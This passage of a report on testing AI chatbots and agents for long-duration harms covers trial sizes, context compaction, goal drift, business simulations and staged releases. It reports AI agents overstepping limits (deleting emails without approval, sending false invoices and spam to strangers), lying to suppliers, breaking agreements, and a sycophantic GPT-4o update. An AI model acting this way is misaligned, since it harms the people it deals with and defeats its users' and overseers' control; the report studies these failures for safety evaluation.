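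The second survey therefore under-represented heavy users and people who had been doing well. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys. If the first figure covers all 1,182 people, part of the fall could be because happier people were less likely to take the second survey.

Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman correction, a standard method that estimates how likely each person was to return, then adjusts the results for the link between returning and the outcome. It works best with a factor that affects whether people return but not how they feel, which here seems to be the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. But researchers can't use the correction to learn what happened to people who left for reasons the survey did not record.

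For a rare, serious harm, the missing people could matter more than everyone who returned. Suppose none of the 439 who returned had been admitted to a psychiatric hospital. The zero-failure bound would be about 0.7%, but it would apply only to people like them. If 12 of the 743 missing people had been admitted, the rate for the original group would be about 1%.

### How the studies compare with the drug rule

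Some chatbot studies reach E1's numbers (about 1,500 people in total, 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year), but without the amount of use those numbers are meant to cover.

| Study | People | Length | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 2,028 (1,820 finished) | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 (981 finished) | 4 weeks | 5.3 minutes a day on average |
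| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | One conversation every other day |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes a day |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 (500 finished) | 2 weeks | None, after at least 15 minutes a day |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 (439 returned) | About 12 months | Chosen by the users |

The main trial by Kirk and colleagues exceeds E1's total, but only about 400 people used each of the five strengths. If none of them had come to serious harm, the zero-failure bound for any one strength would be about 0.75%.

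None of the randomised trials in the table assigned use for more than four weeks, so they provide no evidence at E1's six-month level. The Character.AI survey included 331 people who were still using chatbots after a year, more than three times E1's 100. However, half of the people in the first survey had already used the service for more than a year. Anyone it harmed early on may have stopped using it before the survey began, leaving a group less prone to harm. The researchers also surveyed people only twice, a year apart, so they could have missed a crisis that began and ended in between.

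Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. The heaviest user in OpenAI's trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the weekday conversations add up to at most three hours and 20 minutes over the month. Allan Brooks spent about four times that monthly total with ChatGPT on an average day. These trials therefore barely test the use that causes most concern.

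### How many people a rare harm requires

Most of these trials measure average scores on questionnaires, which a few hundred people per group can estimate fairly well. A rare event such as a psychiatric admission requires a far larger trial. Suppose it happens to 0.1% of ordinary users in a month, and researchers want to know whether heavy use doubles that to 0.2%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

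n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate with ordinary use and p₂ the rate with heavy use. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, each group needs about 23,500 people, or 47,000 in all. Researchers would expect about 24 admissions in the ordinary-use group and 47 in the heavy-use group.

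If the 1,820 people who finished the main trial by Kirk and colleagues were split into two equal groups, and the risk of admission were twice as high in one group, that group would have about two admissions and the other about one. A trial of that size could reliably detect a doubling only if the event happened to at least about 2.5% of ordinary users.

| Trial | People needed per group |
|---|---|
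| One month, everyone follows instructions | 23,500 |
| One month, a fifth of the heavy-use group keeps to ordinary use | 34,300 |
| Six months, with the same monthly rates | 3,900 |
| One month, with people at ten times the normal risk | 2,300 |

The second row is realistic because 19% of the people who finished the 14-day arm of the trial by Zhao and colleagues did not fully comply. The longer trial needs fewer people because each one provides six months of data, and it could also reveal harms that begin after the first month. Recruiting people at higher risk also reduces the number needed, but they are the people most likely to be hurt by taking part.

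A big developer could afford a large trial. OpenAI paid $100 to each person who completed its trial, so paying 47,000 people the same would cost $4.7 million. Employers can also randomise thousands of people at once. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test in which Alibaba gave only some of its 5,940 new customer-service agents an AI assistant, although the test measured their work rather than any harm.

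Keeping people in the trial would be harder. If the same share finished as in OpenAI's trial, researchers would have to recruit about 122,000 people to end up with 47,000. Recruiting extra people would make up the numbers, but researchers still wouldn't know what happened to those who left. Someone in a psychiatric hospital is unlikely to fill in a weekly survey. If 23 of the 47 people admitted to hospital in the heavy-use group dropped out of the trial, while everyone in the other group stayed, the measured difference between the groups would disappear. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the start for permission to check their medical records even if they drop out.

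### Whether people may be assigned to heavy use

Researchers in these trials asked people to use a chatbot for only minutes a day. The main argument for testing longer daily use is that heavy users already spend hours a day with chatbots, with no researcher monitoring them. Without randomised trials of heavy use, it will also remain difficult to tell whether heavy use makes people unwell or whether people who are becoming unwell use chatbots more.

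But these trials would expose participants to suspected harm and offer them little benefit. The harm could also make participants unable to recognise it and quit. Brooks kept going for three weeks, and paying a participant in his state would add a reason to continue. Assigning healthy people to anything like 14 hours of use a day would be very hard to justify.

A more defensible approach is to recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and ask a random half to cut down. This exposes nobody to more use than they had chosen. But cutting down may not reverse harm already done, and people who agree to it may be the least dependent. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most attached users.

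Researchers can also let users choose how long they use the chatbot and randomly assign how it behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did. For people at high risk who already use chatbots, researchers could compare the ordinary version with one designed to be safer, so that no participant gets a chatbot the researchers expect to be worse than the usual one. This would show whether the safer design helps, but not how much harm the chatbot does compared with no chatbot.

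Researchers who want to assign more use could raise it in steps, for example from half an hour a day to one hour and then two, and continue only if nobody has been seriously harmed. This would help protect participants, but it would be weak evidence of safety. With 100 people at each step, seeing no serious harm would still be compatible with a 3% rate of serious harm.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, as well as information each week and advice at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical problems. That is reassuring for ten-minute conversations, but the button works only if people realise that something is wrong. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever. In a trial of heavier use, researchers would also need to track sleep, have a clinician who can withdraw participants, and keep in touch with a friend or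 relative each participant has named beforehand.

The need for consent also limits how a company can experiment on its ordinary users. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and should choose whether to join. This restricts such trials to volunteers, who may differ from other users. Excluding volunteers with a history of psychosis or mania would make a trial safer, but researchers would then learn little about the people whom chatbots may harm most.

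## Testing AI agents on long runs

Long tests of AI agents largely avoid the problem of consent, because no person takes part in most of the run. But this also removes a safeguard, since a chatbot's user can object or leave after every reply, while an agent may carry out hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. People also tend to supervise less as tasks get harder. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of its models' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

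An agent may treat its own mistake as a fact and build on it if nobody corrects it. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet once treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It then failed to restock the machine and declared the business closed. It also sent emails protesting "unauthorized" fees, which would have gone to real people if the agent had been connected to real systems.

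Runs of the same model can also turn out very differently, so one long run is weak evidence of how the next will go. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that capable models made a profit in most Vending-Bench runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered.

### Which measure of length to use

The length of an agent's work can mean the time a person would need for the same task, the time the agent runs, or the number of actions it takes, and these measures can differ greatly.

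METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, this measures task difficulty, not how long the model ran. The estimate helps testers choose realistic tasks, but it is a poor measure of how much model activity a test covers, because one model may need 50 actions for a five-hour task and another 500.

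Running time depends on the speed of the computers and on how many copies of the model work at once. An agent can also be idle for most of a run. In a 72-hour test described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the model Muse paused its own work for more than 40 hours in a row.

Simulated time is also a poor measure of how long a run is. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. When a model's context reached 120,000 tokens, the software deleted the oldest material, except for up to 20 notes the model could keep. The table shows how differently four models got through the same year. A step is one call to the model, which can trigger anything from one action to a dozen.

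| Model | Steps in the simulated year | Deleted text, in full context windows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 432 | About 3.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,017 | About 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1,300 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,628 | Nearly 19 |

An exposure requirement should count actions, since each one is a chance to do harm. Developers should count payments, deletions and messages to outsiders separately because they carry different risks from file reads. They should also report how often the software deleted or summarised the context, which can't be inferred from the number of actions. Hours still matter for faults that depend on the clock, such as the Patriot's rounding error.

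### Instructions lost in summaries

When an agent's context is nearly full, the software running the agent usually has the model summarize the earlier text, then deletes that text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this context compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session unless the agent can find it elsewhere, such as in a file.

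In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a simple instruction after compaction. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user approved. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction at 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

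The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction was a major cause but probably not the only one. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds and five wordings of the follow-up message, so they probably provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would. A tester who stopped every session at 90,000 tokens would probably have concluded that the agent was safe.

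In a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such limits on average. Most of the models that wrote them were small. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). The agents had up to six hours to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, if models that omitted more rules also wrote more summaries. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

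How often compaction happened hardly affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a developer who checked only the scores would have missed the loss. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can see what it is building by rereading its files, while the limits on how it should work often exist only in its context. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone, which fits this explanation.

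An agent that loses a rule in compaction does not always break it. In these tests, the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. The inbox experiment is better evidence that compaction can cause harm, though it used a weaker model.

Developers can prevent much of this loss. The system in *RECAP* (2026) puts the original task back into the context after every summary, which protects rules in the first message but not rules the user adds later. Wang and colleagues used software to keep a separate list of the user's limits and add it to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of the limits. Because agent products can handle summaries differently, results from one may not apply to another that uses the same model.

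A developer could also trigger compaction sooner, to study the twentieth summary without an extremely long run. When Salle and colleagues triggered it at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models wrote 15 to 28 summaries per run, compared with no more than about two at 380,000. But Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter contexts keep more of the limits the user set, so summaries triggered early may look safer than those in the finished product.

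### Whether agents keep to their goals

An agent can also stop pursuing its goal while the instruction is still in its context, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) tested for it by having models manage a simulated investment fund for 30 quarters, which took more than 100,000 tokens. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal.

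The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure, and 1 was the worst possible score. When told to maximise profit without strong wording, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted much less when the instructions called profit their "one and only goal".

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. But each model had only ten runs, and ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

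The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. A longer history could make recovery harder. In a version where the goal changed partway through, two models consistently recovered within ten quarters when the change came after 16 quarters, but only GPT-5.1 did when it came after 32. These results matter for agents that take over work from another model or from an earlier version of themselves, because a test that always starts with an empty context can't reveal this problem.

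Some models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. A tester who checked only the latest purchases would have thought the models had recovered, so tests should check the state of the accounts and files as well as the agent's recent actions.

Clear instructions do not fully prevent agents from breaking rules. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put agents under sustained pressure in a small-business setting, and they broke the rules in two of 15 runs even though the instructions stated the purpose. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Testers also have no standard definition of goal drift, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). An agent that changes its plans after receiving new information may be doing its job well, so testers need to specify beforehand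 which changes count as failures.

### A simulated year in business

Simulated businesses are among the longest tests of agents. They are well suited to studying delayed failures because, *AutoVend* (2026) notes, a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after it makes them.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of about $15,500. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year, which suggests collapses like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's have become less common among leading models. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a simulated startup for a year, and only three consistently ended with more money than they started with. Four of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt in at least one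 run.

These tests could reveal little about uncommon failures, as the table shows. Its last column gives the zero-failure bound for one model if none of its runs failed.

| Test | Length of a one-year run | Runs per model | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 3,000 to 6,000 messages | 5 | 45% |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to 4,000 steps | 5 | 45% |
| YC-Bench | About 500 steps | 3 | 63% |

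Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 runs. A Vending-Bench 2 run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, so 300 runs would produce 18 to 30 billion. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the output would cost $180,000 to $300,000. A large developer could afford this for a major model, but most outside researchers could not.

Evaluators can also learn little about an agent's conduct from its financial results. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. In a version of Vending-Bench where models compete, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 earned the most but broke 11 agreements and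 lied to suppliers.

Andon Labs tells models in Vending-Bench 2 that it will judge them only on their final bank balance. If the competitive version uses similar instructions, this behaviour is evidence of what models do when only the balance counts, and it may be much rarer in ordinary use. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates 90 days of trade between coffee businesses and tests conduct more directly by checking whether agents inflate their figures when under pressure to meet targets.

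### Tests with real money

Bottleneck Labs gave seven models a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used a payment service to send strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unsolicited messages.

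These failures are more convincing than simulated ones, but the people who received the invoices and emails had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers should run such tests in a simulation first, then strictly limit what the agent can send and spend in the real world.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon run five real businesses each, starting on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours under rules that banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. Customers may want a cautious agent, but an agent that does very little has few chances to cause harm, so its clean record would be weak evidence about the safety of a busier agent.

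### Soak tests

Software engineers use soak tests to find faults that build up slowly. They run a system under realistic load for hours or days and record its memory use, response times and errors. A program that fails to release a little memory after each request can pass every short test but run out of memory and crash after a few days.

A soak test for an agent would run many copies on realistic work, each with its own simulated email, accounts and files. The software would record the following at regular intervals, such as every 100 actions, and again after every compaction:

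| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Which of the user's limits are still in the context | Instructions lost in a summary |
| The agent's stored notes | Mistakes that it will reuse later |
| The state of files, accounts and orders | Damage that recent actions do not show |
| Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Harm that is difficult to reverse |
| Repeated actions and idle time | Loops, or a clean record due to inactivity |

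The test also needs to give the agent opportunities to fail throughout the run. If an agent that must ask permission before deleting emails has no reason to delete one after its context has been summarized ten times, the test can't show whether it would still ask. Testers could save a copy of the run just before a summary and another just after, then give both copies the same reason to break the rule. If only the second copy breaks it, and does so across repeated trials, the summary is the likely cause.

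As with conversations, testers should report how many runs reached each length and let runs continue after a first failure. Agents often stop to ask questions, so testers should provide a simulated user who can answer, as a real user might. Otherwise the test may penalise an agent that is right to wait for an answer.

### The limit of testing in hours

Some failures would be so harmful that even a very low rate is unacceptable. Software engineers faced this problem with aircraft controls, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't solve it.

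In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. If the failure rate changes as the system runs, testing takes even longer, because the tester has to estimate the rate separately for each stage.

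Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testers can conclude if they see no failures at all. They also assumed a constant hazard, and a tester who starts with no knowledge of the system. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours. That chance stays above 95% for only about the next 53 hours. A 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of testing without one.

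The same problem applies to agents in wide use. Suppose customers run a developer's agents for a total of 1 million hours a day. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of catastrophic failures is below one a year, the developer would need to test the agents for about 1.1 billion hours without a failure, which equals about three years of customer use. With 10,000 agents running at once, the test would take 12.5 years. But showing with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 30 hours with 100 agents.

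Simulation shortens testing when an agent spends most of its time waiting. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives one a day. In a simulated shop, the tester can likewise skip the overnight waiting. But a language model usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second to make each decision, and the tester also has to check whether it was right.

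Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait until the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times, because the remaining faults were rarer and harder to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the fix count for less after it. This is a serious problem for language models because retraining a model to correct one behaviour can change others.

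A developer who adds a second model to check the first also cannot multiply their failure rates, because both may miss the same dangerous actions. If each missed one dangerous action in 1,000 independently, both would miss only one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. Language models trained on much the same text may well have the same weakness.

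## What must be left until after release

Test results also go out of date when a developer replaces the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A six-month trial starting the day Fable 5 came out would end in December, a month after Anthropic replaced the model for the second time.

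Finishing the trial before release would mean holding the model back for six months. A developer could instead keep the participants on the old version until the trial ends, then decide how much of the evidence applies to the version everyone else uses. The model's name is a poor guide to how much applies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year without changing its name, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

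### When evidence about an old version still counts

Makers of biological drugs, such as antibodies, have a similar problem. They often change how they make a drug, for example to produce more of it, and each change could alter the product slightly. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005) sets out Q5E, the guideline on such changes written by the ICH, which also wrote E1. A company does not have to repeat its trials if it can show that the new product is "highly similar" to the old one and that enough is known about the drug to predict that any remaining differences will do no harm.

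The company starts with laboratory comparisons and moves on to animal or human studies only if necessary, according to a later guideline from the European Medicines Agency (2007). The last column of the table lists suggested equivalent steps for AI models.

| Result of the laboratory comparison | What the drug company does | Possible step for a new model version |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant differences | Relies on its earlier trials | Count the old version's trials |
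| No differences, but the tests may be too crude to find them | Runs better tests, or studies in animals or people | Run longer conversations, with other simulated users and judges |
| Differences that experience suggests are harmless | Justifies this and relies on its earlier trials | Count the old trials and publish the reasons |
| Differences that might do harm | Considers studies in animals or people, because more laboratory work is unlikely to settle the matter | Run a new, shorter trial with people |

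The guideline applies only to highly similar products, and even a big improvement can make two products too different to qualify. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored far better than the August version at avoiding emotional reliance, so a trial of the August version would be weak evidence about how people fare with the October one.

Several of Q5E's warnings apply almost directly to AI. The routine tests a company runs on every batch are generally not enough to judge a manufacturing change, because the company chose them to confirm ordinary quality. A developer's standard benchmarks have the same weakness. Small changes can also have delayed effects. For example, a trace of a protein-destroying enzyme might show up only when the drug breaks down over a long period. Some risks, such as immune reactions, could be higher when patients take the drug for a long time.

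Drug makers often know which features of a molecule affect its safety, but nobody can reliably predict how changing a language model's parameters will affect its behaviour. Developers therefore have to compare the model's behaviour before and after a change, including late in long conversations.

They can do this efficiently by giving both versions the same conversations. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 separate long conversations, stops each at a late user message and has each version write the next reply. The old version fails in 50 conversations and the new one in 55, including 40 in which both fail. The new version's failure rate is then 0.5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about one point. If the developer had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 conversations, the margin would have been about two points, and reducing it to one point would have taken about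 4,000 conversations per version.

The developer should decide beforehand how much worse the new version can be and still pass. With a limit of two points, this result would pass. The developer should also run new simulated conversations with each version, because a test of single replies can't show whether the new version would have taken the conversation in a different direction.

Small changes can add up, so Q5E tells companies to look at drift over time as well as at the latest change. If a developer allowed each of five updates to be two points worse than the one before, the last could be ten points worse than the version people used in the trial. Developers should therefore also compare each new version with the trial version.

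### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

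OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery.
- **Safety tests.** The tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.
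- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI released the update because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The trial with users relied on the same kind of rating, along with people's preferences and how much they used the model. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing, so a larger trial with the same measurements would probably have produced equally good results.

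The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined. So testing each change separately would not have been enough.

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Kirk and colleagues later found that such short-term feedback can change. In their four-week trial, people's early preference for a warmer chatbot shrank by more than half.

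OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This is fast compared with a drug recall. But Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversation took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. A new version that is no worse than the old one may still be unsafe, so comparing versions is useful only if the developer also knows how safe the old one was.

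### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to growing groups of users and decides at each step whether to continue. Each group's use adds to the exposure the model had in testing. Anthropic did something like this with its Mythos models, giving Mythos Preview to a strictly limited group from early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Two months later it released Fable 5 to the public, saying that safeguards would pass requests on some topics to a less capable model.

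That first group consisted of organisations using the model to secure their software. Their use could reveal a lot about its hacking ability but little about how it treats a lonely person late at night. A developer that wants to learn about long-duration use has to include heavy users in the early groups.

The number of users a developer must monitor depends on the failure it wants to detect. If 3,000 randomly chosen users have no serious failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For harms that also occur without the model, the developer needs a comparison group that stays on the old version. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate, a developer would need about 112,000 users on each version for a week. Detecting a 10% increase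 would take about 2.4 million on each.

No trial before release could include two groups of 2.4 million people. ChatGPT, however, had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and the two groups would be less than half a percent of them. A group of 112,000 would include only about 1,120 people from the top 1% of users by time spent, so the developer should sample heavy users separately.

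Waiting times matter as much as group sizes. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within about a day, which was too short to reveal a harm that takes three weeks to develop. A four-week wait would have been long enough for a spiral like Brooks's to run its course, if anyone in the group had one. But Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for only 12 weeks and Fable 5.1 for ten, so one such wait would take up a third or more of that time, and developers will be tempted to shorten it.

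The developer should write its stopping rules before the first group starts. One confirmed case might be enough to stop the release if the model is clearly at fault and the harm is severe, such as when it encourages someone to stop taking antipsychotic medication. For sleeplessness or signs of mania, the rule has to compare rates between the two versions. If the developer checks those rates every day, it should use a statistical method designed for repeated checks, or chance alone will eventually trigger the rule.

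The rules should also cover warnings that are hard to measure. OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to good ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when the trial with users looks good.

### How safe use can support the next step

Expanding a release seems natural if nothing has gone wrong so far, but the developer still has to decide by how much. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works this out for self-driving vehicles. Its method gives the chance that a system will get through a planned amount of use without a mishap, meaning a failure of the kind being counted.

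The method starts with P, the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. A developer has to estimate this from its tests before release. If the system does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through all past use without a mishap. If the planned use is k times as large as the past use, the chance of getting through both is x^(k+1). After past use with no mishaps, the chance of none in the planned use is:

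R = [P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value makes R lowest. For example, suppose a developer is 90% sure that a system has no such fault and plans five times as much use as it has already had. R is lowest, at 94%, for a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far.

The table shows how sure the developer must be beforehand, for three levels of confidence that the planned use will have no mishap.

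| Planned use compared with past use | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

When the steps are modest, past use provides much of the confidence the developer wants. In the bottom row, the developer must already be almost as confident as it wants to become, so past use adds almost nothing.

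A developer that is 82% sure a model has no fault could double total use at each step and remain 95% confident of completing that step without a mishap. Going from 10,000 user-weeks to a billion would take 17 steps. If the developer were 92% sure, total use could grow sixfold at each step, and the same increase would take seven steps. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of a mishap ever occurring cannot exceed the original chance of a fault, which is 18% or 8% here, so the 5% risks do not keep adding up.

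Growth also uses up the planned amount faster. With k at 5, a year of safe operation supports five more years if the number of vehicles stays fixed, but a little under a year and a half more if new vehicles join at a steady rate from the start.

### What the method assumes

Few people would be 82% sure that a chatbot has no fault that could ever cause harm. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars on public roads, and offer a version of the argument for systems that fail very rarely. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. It tests one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. After those 13 car-months without an accident, the developer can be 90% confident of another 39 without one, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars.

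This version works only while the planned use is small enough that the remaining failure rate doesn't matter. If a developer were confident that a chatbot failed no more than once in 10 million user-weeks, the limit would be about 100,000 user-weeks, which a billion weekly users would reach in one minute. The method therefore suits the first small groups in a release, or agents that do a narrow job, much better than a chatbot that is already widely used.

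The initial confidence also needs good evidence. The developers of the first Ariane 5 rocket were presumably confident enough to launch it, but its control system was certain to destroy it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how far self-driving cars must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles. A developer that is already 90% sure its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one that is 10% sure needs 476 million.

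Past use must also resemble future use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter conditions. The employees and volunteers who first try a new chatbot may differ even more from the people who later turn to it in a crisis. The system must stay the same too. A developer may count an earlier version's record only if it can show convincingly that the changes did not make the system less safe, which raises the same problem of comparability.

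For long use, the method's most serious weakness is that it counts only the total amount of use, which works only if the hazard is constant over time. A developer should therefore apply the method separately to each stretch of use, such as the first week and the second month, once enough people have reached it.

Under this method, a single mishap removes all confidence. That is sensible after an early disaster in a system that should almost never fail. For common failures, such as occasional flattery, the developer should estimate the rate and compare it with a limit.

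### What monitoring can count

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes four safety steps: two stages of training, tests before release, and finally monitoring after release. Japan relies on this kind of monitoring when it approves a drug after tests on fewer patients. A chatbot developer can search real conversations and measure how often the model gives a bad reply at turn 200 without simulating the first 199 turns.

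OpenAI used such monitoring for its October 2025 estimates. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. At a billion weekly users, the two percentages would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

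These figures do not show how often ChatGPT responded badly or whether it contributed to anyone's condition. They are also uncertain. If only 0.02% of users truly had signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system wrongly flagged another 0.05%, the result would still be 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events, and it expects the figures to change as its methods improve.

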